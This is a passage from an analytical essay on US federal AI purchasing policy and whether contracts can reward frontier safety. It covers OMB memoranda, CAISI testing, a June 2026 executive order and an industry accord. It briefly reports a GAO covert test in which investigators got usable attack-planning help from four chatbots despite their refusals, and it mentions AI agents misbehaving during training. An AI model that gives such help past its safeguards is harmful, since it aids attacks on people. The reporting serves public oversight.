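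Anthropic's commitments fit this pattern. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it without waiting for its rivals, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic doesn't need a federal contract as a reason to accept the evaluators, and a contract would be far too small to pay for the slowdown. Contracts are most likely to matter for practices that cost tens of millions of dollars a year and that a developer would otherwise skip.

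### Why sell for a dollar?

OpenAI almost certainly lost money on federal use of ChatGPT by charging $1 per agency. It must have expected some other benefit, and several are possible.

The most obvious benefit is future sales. Once an agency's staff have built their work around one product, switching to another is expensive. Tillipman, whom FedScoop quotes, describes switching as "unwinding months of institutional dependency". Staff may also refuse to give the tools up. Thomson Reuters found that 27 percent of government professionals already used AI tools their organization had not approved.

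Political goodwill was probably another reason. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) presented the offer as support for the Trump administration's AI plans. A developer that needs permits for data centers, or hopes to influence regulation, might think that goodwill is worth a year of cheap subscriptions.

Federal work may also help a developer win other customers. A hospital or bank that can't inspect a model's security itself might trust a model that federal agencies already use. Classified work is harder for competitors to match because it requires staff with security clearances and approved systems, which take time to set up. Nobody has published a good estimate of what either advantage is worth.

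These side benefits make the first premise more plausible than it looks from the contract prices alone. But the longer an agency uses one developer's model, the more it depends on that model and the less likely it is to enforce a safety condition by dropping the developer, so *q* can fall while *V* and *S* rise.

The Defense Department's break with Anthropic suggests that agencies can switch faster than Tillipman's warning implies. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June 2026, less than four months after the president's order, the department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The department had an incentive to make the change sound easy, and the remaining workflows may include the hardest to replace. It could also turn to other capable developers, an option an agency would not have if it threatened all of them at once.

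### Losing more than the contract

A developer that loses an ordinary competition gives up *V* and perhaps some of *S*. A developer designated a supply chain risk can lose private customers as well. The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic in March 2026 ended the company's military contracts and barred other defense contractors from using its technology, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a summary of Al Jazeera and Reuters reports in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A contractor barred from using a supplier in its defense work may find it simpler to drop the supplier everywhere than to keep two sets of tools.

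Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a federal court in California in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Company executives also described disrupted negotiations with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million. MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says* likewise presents the loss as a possibility. Adevărul later reported Anthropic's claim that the exclusion had already cost it billions in missed business, but noted that this was the company's own estimate and that no court had awarded the sum as damages.

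Anthropic was vaguer with investors, telling them it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the events of February and March. Reuters' account of the prospectus gives no dollar figure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protections.

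If the claim of billions in losses is right, nearly all the loss must come from private customers, because the agency contracts are too small to account for it. There are good reasons to doubt the claim. Anthropic was asking the courts for quick relief, which gave it an incentive to emphasize the harm. Its quarterly revenue also more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, during the dispute. On November 19, eight weeks after an appeals court upheld the designation, investors bought $81.3 billion of its stock.

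The dispute could still have caused a large loss, since Anthropic might have grown even faster without it. A California judge had also temporarily blocked a parallel designation on March 26, so the company's results don't show how an exclusion would have affected it if no court had intervened.

Even a cautious version of Anthropic's estimate, in which exclusion would cost a developer $2 billion a year in private business, changes the worked example. With *V* still at $100 million and a one-in-five chance that non-compliance leads to exclusion, refusing to comply would cost the developer $420 million on average. That is enough to justify the delay costing $113 million, but not the one costing $565 million. On these numbers, the private business lost through exclusion is worth about 20 times as much as the federal contracts.

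The threat could be even larger for developers that sell the government more than AI. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, told investors that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business. An exclusion that also covered SpaceX could endanger its government rocket launches as well as Grok subscriptions. Google and Microsoft could also lose far more than their AI contracts, because they sell agencies cloud services and office software.

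The government also has powers outside procurement that can hurt a developer much faster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic's revenue from all its models averaged about $127 million a day that quarter, so a day without sales would have cost it more revenue than the $100 million in annual federal profit assumed here.

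Anthropic's response to the designation suggests that it, too, sees exclusion as far worse than losing a contract. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms, and challenges only the designation.

Yet Anthropic resisted the threat and kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, even though it expected to lose billions. The inequality can't explain this unless *C* includes things that are hard to price, such as the founders' convictions and the risk that employees would leave. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A developer would probably give in more easily to a demand for more safety testing than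 to a demand that it abandon limits it had publicly defended.

Other developers may instead have learned from the dispute that taking public positions on AI safety can hurt their chances of winning federal contracts. Anthropic told investors that its own positions could lead to unfavorable treatment in government procurement, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage. A developer that shares this view and wants federal contracts has a financial reason to say less about safety.

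## Safety requirements in the White House budget office's AI purchasing memoranda

The second premise is that contract terms can cover a developer's safety practices. In civilian purchasing, such terms would appear in four OMB memoranda, two issued in 2024 under President Biden and two that replaced them in April 2025 under President Trump. Nearly all their requirements concern the system an agency is buying and what the agency will do with it. A few of the 2024 requirements came closer to covering how developers train and test the models they offer all customers, but OMB withdrew them before they could have had much effect.

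### Safe for the agency, careless with the public

Product conditions apply to the system an agency buys, and developer conditions apply to how the company handles all its models. A requirement is a product condition if the developer could comply by changing only the copy it delivers to the agency, for example by adding a filter or an activity log. A requirement to protect the developer's main model from theft is a developer condition, because changing the agency's copy wouldn't protect the main model.

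Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a model to summarize disability claims. Staff try it on 1,000 old claims, find the summaries accurate and confirm that no personal data leaves the department's network. The model is safe for this job. But the developer also publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, without checking whether the model could help someone make a virus more contagious. The department's tests would not reveal that danger because they only cover disability claims.

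OMB had reasons to concentrate on product conditions. Its memoranda bind agencies rather than companies, and the underlying statutes concern the government's own use of AI. OMB also defined the risks agencies should manage as those that arise when AI informs or carries out a decision or action. That definition does not easily cover a third party's misuse of the developer's public model.

### The first 2024 memorandum

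OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, dealt mainly with "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could seriously affect people, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to adopt minimum practices for these systems or stop using them.

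An agency had to write an impact assessment, test the AI system in realistic conditions and have the results reviewed by someone who hadn't helped develop it. The agency then had to keep monitoring the system. If the system affected people's rights, the agency also had to look for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human.

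These duties affected vendors indirectly. For example, an agency that couldn't examine a model's training data had to get "sufficient descriptive information from the vendor" to complete its assessment. If it couldn't inspect the model directly, it could query it and study the answers. A developer had to be open enough for the agency to complete this work, but it didn't have to test for dangers unrelated to the agency's use.

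M-24-10 also had a section on purchasing, but contracting officers could ignore its recommendations and still comply. OMB encouraged agencies to put risk management requirements into contracts for generative AI, especially for "dual-use foundation models", the Biden administration's term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. It suggested requiring "adequate testing and safeguards" and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Its examples of risks were discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe and deceptive outputs.

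### What generative AI vendors had to document

Six months later, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18, made some of these suggestions mandatory. The requirements covered general-purpose generative AI bought for use across an agency, such as a chatbot for all its staff, even if it was added to an existing cloud contract.

Contracts for these systems had to require the vendor to document how the model "was or will be trained and evaluated", including the data, computing power and model architecture. The vendor also had to document its pre-deployment tests, the results of red-teaming by its own staff or outsiders, and what it had done about any problems. The documents were supposed to be detailed enough for an agency to understand the basis for the conclusions and, if practicable, reproduce the results.

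This let officials see the developer's general testing, since a company normally tests its main model before adapting it for one customer. But the requirement covered only documents and set no minimum standard for the tests, so a vendor that had run a few weak tests could comply by describing them well.

Disclosure can still change how a company behaves. OMB wanted the documentation to be public where feasible, which would have let researchers and private customers compare developers. A vendor that invented test results would also have risked a suit under the False Claims Act. A vendor that honestly reported doing very little would have had less incentive to change.

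In M-24-18, OMB also encouraged agencies to require that the documentation cover nine categories of risk, beginning with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other categories included false content, privacy and copyright. Agencies could accept documents from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) as part of what the vendor had to provide. A developer that had already let the institute test its model would therefore have had less paperwork. This small reward for cooperating with government safety testing was the closest any of the four memoranda came to a selective incentive for frontier safety.

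The most far-reaching requirement for developers was that vendors make "best efforts" to remove known child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images from their training data. Because a developer can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each customer, complying would have changed the model it sold to everyone. OMB could evidently put conditions on developers in its purchasing guidance, but it included none about protecting models from theft or about whether a company should release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

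One recommendation could have worked against a cautious developer. To encourage competition, OMB told agencies to consider whether vendors made it easy to switch to other products, and gave open-source licenses for AI models as an example of good practice. A company that kept its model's weights private because the model could help people make weapons would have looked worse on this measure than one that published them. Openness was only one of many factors, but OMB made no exception for models that were dangerous to publish.

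Few developers are likely to have changed anything in response to M-24-18. For contracts that did not involve rights- or safety-impacting uses, it applied only to solicitations and renewals from March 23, 2025, 180 days after OMB issued it. OMB rescinded it eleven days later, on April 3.

### Testing for national security

In October 2024, between the two pairs of OMB memoranda, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that dealt much more directly with dangerous capabilities. The White House (2024) told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests would measure whether a model could assist cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the creation of other models that could do these things. The Energy Department was to lead testing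 for nuclear risks.

Under the memorandum, these tests were "subject to private sector cooperation", and a developer that declined them could still compete for government contracts. The agency that wanted a model, rather than the institute, was responsible for judging whether it suited a national security use, and that agency would naturally concentrate on its own task.

Elsewhere, the memorandum came close to proposing procurement as a reward. It called for "incentivizing innovation in safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" when the government selected contractors. A working group led by the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was to recommend changes to the purchasing rules, including objective measures of AI safety, for the FAR Council to consider. The recommendations were due in May 2025, 210 days after the memorandum and four months into President Trump's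 second term.

An accompanying document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum practices for others. DataGuidance lists risk assessment, testing in a realistic context, operator training and human oversight among the practices. These requirements again applied to how agencies used AI. The Trump administration issued its own security memorandum on AI in June 2026.

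### The 2025 replacements

The Trump administration presented its new OMB memoranda as a way to speed up federal AI adoption. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in the government's use of AI (White House, 2025).

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, kept much of the earlier system but merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, health, access to government services or critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients and deciding who keeps a benefit.

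For each high-impact use, an agency has to test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor the results. It must also train the people who operate the system, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and give users and the public a way to comment. An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the AI.

The presumed high-impact uses include designing and developing hazardous biological agents. A federal laboratory would have to assess a model before relying on its advice for such work. But the memorandum does not cover advice the same model gives to members of the public.

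Agencies could already waive minimum practices before 2025, although National Law Review lists waivers among that year's main changes. Under both M-24-10 and M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". M-25-21 added an exemption for pilot programs, which can go ahead without the full set of practices if they are limited in size and length and the chief AI officer certifies them.

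The purchasing rules changed more. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, contains no separate requirements for generative AI and does not mention red-teaming. Agencies must, to the greatest extent practicable, test the products vendors offer, and contracts must let them keep testing after the purchase. Like the tests for high-impact uses, these tests measure how well and how safely the system does the agency's work.

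The table compares the two pairs of memoranda.

| Subject | M-24-10 and M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-21 and M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for the agency's own use | Required for rights- and safety-impacting AI | Kept for high-impact AI |
| Impact assessment and independent review within the agency | Required | Kept |
| Waivers | Allowed | Kept, with a new exemption for pilots |
| Limits on training commercial models with agency data | Included | Kept for nonpublic data, unless the agency consents |
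| Protection against dependence on one vendor | Included | Kept |
| Documents on training and red-teaming of general-purpose generative AI | Required | Dropped |
| Coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Encouraged | Dropped |
| Removal of known sexual abuse images from training data | Best efforts required | Dropped |
| Reports of serious AI incidents, within 72 hours or another timely period | Required where practicable for rights- and safety-impacting AI | Dropped |
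| Notice to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped, though appeals remain |
| Preference for American AI | None | Added |

OMB also narrowed its protection for disclosing test results. The 2024 purchasing memorandum prohibited contracts from stopping agencies from disclosing how they tested a system or what they found. The 2025 version only protects an agency's ability to disclose a vendor's testing "internally". An agency can therefore accept a contract that prevents it from telling the public about a serious flaw it discovers in a widely used model.

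The protections against dependence on one vendor could make a future safety condition more effective. OMB wants vendors to transfer knowledge to agency staff, make data and models portable, and be clear about licenses and prices. If an agency can move its work to another developer, its threat to drop an unsafe one is more believable, which raises *q*, the chance that a developer would lose its contract for non-compliance. OMB included these protections to save money and promote competition, but they would help agencies enforce any condition.

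Agencies can still ask for more than OMB requires. M-25-22 does not stop a contracting officer from requesting red-team results, and M-25-21 encourages agencies to develop their own practices. But OMB tells agencies to keep their AI risk policies to "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy and responsible use. An officer who added a test for biological weapons knowledge to a contract for office software would have to explain why the test was necessary.

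OMB has since added other conditions, including those on ideological neutrality in a later memorandum, M-26-04.

### The preference for American AI

Both 2025 memoranda declare it US policy "to buy American" and to maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States". This condition applies to the developer as much as the product, so a Chinese company can't satisfy it by changing or improving the version it sells to an agency. OMB was therefore willing to have agencies consider facts about a model's maker that they could not learn by testing the model.

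The preference for American AI does not reward safety among the leading American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta are based in the United States, so they qualify whether or not they test their models carefully. If anything, the preference slightly reduces the government's bargaining power, because an agency that discourages foreign models has fewer alternatives when it threatens to stop buying from an American developer.

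M-25-21's list of definitions does not include American-made AI, and the memorandum does not say how much of the work on a model must take place in the United States. A company might train a model in Texas with staff in London and data labeled in Kenya, then run it in data centers around the world. The policy also applies only as far as other law allows, and OMB did not tell agencies how much weight to give it when scoring offers. An agency can easily follow the policy when choosing between an American chatbot and a Chinese one, but it will be harder to apply to an American product built on a foreign open-weight model.

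### How far agencies have complied

Outsiders can't easily tell how well agencies have followed these memoranda, because OMB relies on agencies to report on themselves. Each agency decides which of its systems count as high-impact, and its own chief AI officer grants the waivers. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers and of any decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. It must also publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036.

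Most agencies must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Defense Department does not have to list individual uses. The inventories show what agencies use AI for and can show whether agencies claim to have followed the minimum practices. They are much less useful for finding out what a vendor promised in its contract or whether it kept the promise.

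Even less information is available about M-24-18. Agencies had to notify OMB of their progress within 180 days, but OMB did not require them to publish these notices. OMB rescinded the memorandum eleven days after that deadline.

Under the replacement memoranda, agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI. M-25-22 covered only solicitations and contract renewals from the end of September 2025. GSA announced the one-dollar deals for ChatGPT and Claude in August 2025, after OMB had withdrawn the previous purchasing memorandum and before M-25-22 took effect, so neither memorandum's contract requirements seem to have applied when agencies first got the chatbots.

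Confusion may also have been a problem. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggled to combine the growing body of AI guidance with ordinary purchasing rules, especially when deciding at what point in a purchase to do the risk and impact assessments. An agency that does its assessment after signing the contract has lost its best chance to demand information from the vendor.

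The purchasing memoranda also do not cover many federal uses of frontier models. M-24-18 and M-25-22 exempt the intelligence agencies and any AI used as part of a national security system. They also exempt common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text.

### Two imaginary developers

Two hypothetical American developers, Alder and Birch, sell equally capable models at the same price. Alder tests its models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and delays a release if the results are bad, but it is a poor supplier to agencies. It gives them little information about its training data, is slow to arrange trials and is vague about who owns what. Birch answers every questionnaire, helps agencies run their own tests and writes clear contracts, but it barely checks for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model to the public.

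Under M-24-10, Birch would win a contract for a system to help decide benefit claims. The agency would need information about the training data for its impact assessment, and Alder's tests for weapons knowledge would not measure whether the model treated claimants fairly. For an ordinary office chatbot, M-24-10 gave neither company a clear advantage, though Alder could benefit if the contracting officer followed OMB's suggestion to ask for red-team results.

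Alder's best chance would have been under M-24-18. To win a contract for an agency-wide chatbot, it would have to document its testing, which it could do at little expense by writing up tests it had already run. Birch could comply by describing the few tests it had done. Alder's advantage would therefore depend on whether the agency also asked about chemical and biological risks, which OMB encouraged but did not require. If the agency did ask, Birch would have to run new tests or admit that it had none to report. Alder could then win, because the agency was supposed to compare products on safety as well as price and performance.

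The 2024 national security memorandum would also have put little pressure on Birch. Alder would probably have volunteered its models for the AI Safety Institute's tests, but Birch could have declined and still been allowed to compete for contracts.

Birch again has the advantage under the 2025 memoranda. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment for each high-impact use, which Birch makes easier to complete. M-25-22 favors Birch's clear terms on data, ownership and switching vendors. If Alder improved its paperwork to match, the agency would choose on performance or price. Birch might well be better on both, because it spends less on testing and releases its models sooner.

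In the real market, the companies that test most carefully may also write the best documentation, since both jobs need skilled staff and good records. Agencies that reward good documentation would then tend to choose careful developers without meaning to. But this would stop working once companies started to win contracts through their documentation. Birch could hire a few technical writers for far less than the cost of a serious testing program, and its documentation would soon look as good as a careful developer's.

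The test *q*(*V* + *S*) > *C* gives the same result. An agency that asks only for what the 2025 memoranda require will not drop a developer for skipping tests of dangerous capabilities, so *q* is zero for testing. The left side is therefore zero, however much the developer earns from federal contracts (*V*) or gains from them in other ways (*S*). For documentation, *q* is much higher and *C* is small. The memoranda's requirements therefore give Alder a good reason to improve its documentation but give Birch no reason to start testing.

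## Who could judge whether a developer is safe

The third premise is that the buyer can tell which developers comply. A contracting officer can't do this alone. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, can measure a model's capabilities, and outside auditors could check how a company behaves if it gave them enough access. But neither the OMB memoranda nor the executive order of June 2, 2026, requires a buyer to consult CAISI or an auditor.

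### What a contracting officer can't test

Suppose a contracting officer wants to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. She asks it for instructions and it refuses. The model may not know the answer, or a filter may have blocked an answer that a more persistent user could get. To find out, she would need a version without the filter, a chemist to judge its replies, and possibly classified information about what real attackers find difficult. Tillipman writes that agency buying teams generally lack the expertise, test environments and access to classified threat information.

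The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has shown that a refusal is weak evidence of safety. In spring 2026 it covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Investigators used two of them to plan a bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or triggered other safeguards, such as suspending accounts, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

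GAO judged the plans largely viable, but its investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between platforms. An agency choosing between Claude and Gemini would have learned that determined users could get past the safeguards on both, but not which was safer.

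The officer needs to know some things that she couldn't learn from even a month of questioning a chatbot, such as how well the company protects the model's weights from theft and whether anyone there has the power to stop a release.

### Four kinds of evidence

A buyer could rely on the seller's own statement, a system card (the developer's report, published with a new model, on its tests and their results), government testing or an outside audit. The table shows what the buyer could learn from each.

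| Question | Seller's statement | System card | Government test | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model help with a cyberattack or a weapon? | The seller's claim | The developer's own results | Measures this directly | Only if the auditor runs tests |
| Did the developer run the tests it promised? | The seller's claim | Describes the tests | Usually no answer | Yes, from internal records |
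| Does the developer protect the model from theft? | The seller's claim | A partial description | Usually no answer | Yes, at the time of the audit |
| Have its AI agents misbehaved during training? | The seller's claim | Only what the developer noticed and chose to report | Usually no answer | Yes, if the auditor sees complete logs |
| Are its precautions good enough? | The seller's opinion | The developer's opinion | Only if the government has set a standard | Only if the auditor has a standard |

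The seller's statement costs almost nothing to obtain, and the False Claims Act gives the seller a reason to be truthful about specific facts. But companies can also be mistaken, as some defense contractors were when they rated their own cybersecurity.

A system card contains more detail, which lets outside experts look for weaknesses in the tests. But the developer chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model and writes up the results. If its staff barely try to get dangerous information out of a model, the card may truthfully report that they found none. Developers also write system cards for the public rather than for a particular buyer. An agency could make a card more useful by having the developer certify in the contract that it is accurate and omits no relevant test.

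### What CAISI can measure

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to evaluate their models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit President Trump's AI plan. Meta was not among the five, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the agreements as covering every major American frontier lab. By May 5, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

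Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. CAISI can therefore distinguish a model that can't explain how to make a nerve agent from one whose safeguards stop it from doing so. Its evaluators can also draw on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

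But CAISI has no public pass mark, so a completed assessment doesn't mean that a model passed. A developer could truthfully tell a buyer that the government had tested its model even if the results were alarming. The figure of 40 assessments also doesn't show how thorough they were or whether any led a developer to change a release. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer that disliked the results could stop taking part.

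CAISI's closest link to purchasing is its March 2026 agreement to support evaluations for GSA's USAi platform. Tillipman sees the agreement as a sign that the government is starting to rely on central testing when it buys AI. The agreement could give agencies expertise they lack. But most agencies using USAi will want to know how well a model does their own work, and CAISI could help them with that without telling them about weapons risks.

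Buyers also can't read what CAISI finds. About a week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. Tillipman, who cites the report, adds that testing continued internally. In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the office had stopped publishing its research. By then its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

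Some of the office's work still reaches the public. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might serve a harmful purpose. A buyer could use results like these to compare how models handle risky chemistry, but not to learn what CAISI found in a particular model before its release.

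CAISI would need to be much larger to serve every federal buyer. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic took in more than that every hour and a half during the third quarter of 2026. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days in April, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in.

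Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI to report to it informally. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury CAISI's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention. Both could happen, but independence matters more once contracts depend on the results. The administration has been fighting Anthropic in court, so if CAISI declared an Anthropic model unsafe, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was technical. They would have the same doubt about a good result for a company the president favored.

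### The executive order of June 2

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a second kind of government testing, run by national security agencies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials.

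The developer's part is voluntary. While a model is in development, the company can ask whether the model meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure who need to fix their software before attackers can exploit it. The company and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tillipman.

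The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that developers still decide when to release a model and that the government cannot veto the release.

The covered label has two drawbacks for a buyer interested in safety. It concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model could be excellent at helping people make viruses and never receive it. And a careful company with a powerful model would get the label, while a reckless company with a weaker model would not. Tillipman therefore calls it a risk label rather than a seal of approval. An agency that avoided covered models would penalize capable developers, and the order directs CISA to help agencies and local authorities obtain these models for defense, where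 appropriate. A safety condition would have to ignore the label and reward developers for volunteering models for review.

The government apparently met its August deadline. A White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the framework's terms shortly before the White House briefed companies on it. It added that companies outside the briefing might find it hard to decide whether to take part if the White House didn't publish the framework. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still not public.

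The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A contracting officer who gave a developer credit for joining the framework would have to rely heavily on such faith, because she couldn't read what the developer had agreed to do.

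### How buying could make the scheme compulsory

The disclaimer rules out using this part of the order to require a license to release a model, but it doesn't stop an agency from preferring to buy from companies that volunteered. Tillipman argues that the government could make the scheme compulsory for its suppliers in three ways, each less formal and less visible than the one before.

Congress could write participation in the scheme into a purchasing statute, as it did with software accessibility. Otherwise, the president could make the scheme purchasing policy through OMB memoranda, changes to the FAR or class deviations. Even without a general rule, agencies could score participation when comparing offers or consider it when deciding whether a company is responsible. Main contractors could also require it from the developers whose models they use.

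WilmerHale, like Tillipman, thinks the scheme could become a requirement, and warned its clients that the order's voluntary terms "may well migrate into procurement standards". The suspension of CMMC's outside audits shows that a requirement can later be relaxed when suppliers object, which is a reason for some caution about this prediction.

The developers' reaction fits Tillipman's argument but doesn't prove it. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access, and Anthropic praised the order. Both knew what had happened to Anthropic when it defied the Defense Department. But she also offers a more conventional explanation, that companies that help write a voluntary scheme can shape its terms and then use it to argue against a mandatory one.

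A new purchasing statute seems more likely than it did in June. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, is about to chair the Senate committee that oversees federal purchasing. She has called for AI safety legislation and promised an early hearing on the risks to homeland security. The executive branch could act much faster, within whatever limits the courts put on the president's power over contractors. An individual agency could act fastest, by adding a sentence to a solicitation, although Tillipman doesn't cite an agency that has done so. As long as the framework stays secret, the agency could ask only whether a developer had taken part.

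Even that request might change developers' behavior, because a developer that uses the 30 days for its own final tests loses little or no time. Small federal contracts could be enough to make taking part worthwhile.

### Whether the standard can be secret

Tillipman mainly objects to basing purchasing decisions on a test that nobody outside the government can examine. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives companies no enforceable rights. A company that loses a contract can normally challenge the published terms or the way the agency scored its offer. But if it lost because of the NSA's decision, it might never learn how the NSA reached that decision, and a judge might not be able to examine the benchmark properly.

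The case for secrecy is also strong. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass them without making the models any safer. The questions might also describe attack methods that criminals could use. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, made a similar point about DualChem, saying that models learn widely distributed tests and that governments need their own.

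Tillipman would publish the test method and explain what the result means, but withhold the questions and put the threat details in a classified annex. Under her plan, CAISI would set the public standard, the NSA would supply the classified information, and accredited outside assessors would do much of the testing. A single institution with early access to every powerful model would be an attractive target for spies, and dividing the work would avoid creating one.

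Tillipman's plan suits purchasing better than the one in the order, because an agency could tell every seller in advance what requirements it had to meet, and a rejected seller could dispute the result. But her plan would give the decision to CAISI, which has no permanent director and a tiny budget. She acknowledges that CAISI would need money and legal authority from Congress, so her plan would take much longer to put in place than a new contract clause.

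### Outside auditors and the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length.

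Each company agreed to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. It also agreed to have both an internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator check these controls, and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement.

The accord's four commitments are the sort of developer conditions missing from OMB's memoranda, but a developer that ignored them would not lose a sale. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*. The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations later. An agency could already copy them into a contract and ask the developer to certify that it had met them.

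Certification would mean little if the audits were weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing. The companies are to work out the standards together. The auditor is to decide whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a developer with very modest controls could pass if they worked as designed.

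The choice of auditor is another problem. A developer that pays for its own audit may prefer a firm that asks few questions, and more careful firms then lose business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules governing auditors partly for this reason. According to the Associated Press, developers can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that auditors need the underlying records, including what data a company used for training, how its models changed and what they did after deployment. Everpure sells products for keeping these records, but it is hard to see how an auditor could do the job without the records themselves.

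### When the agents got out

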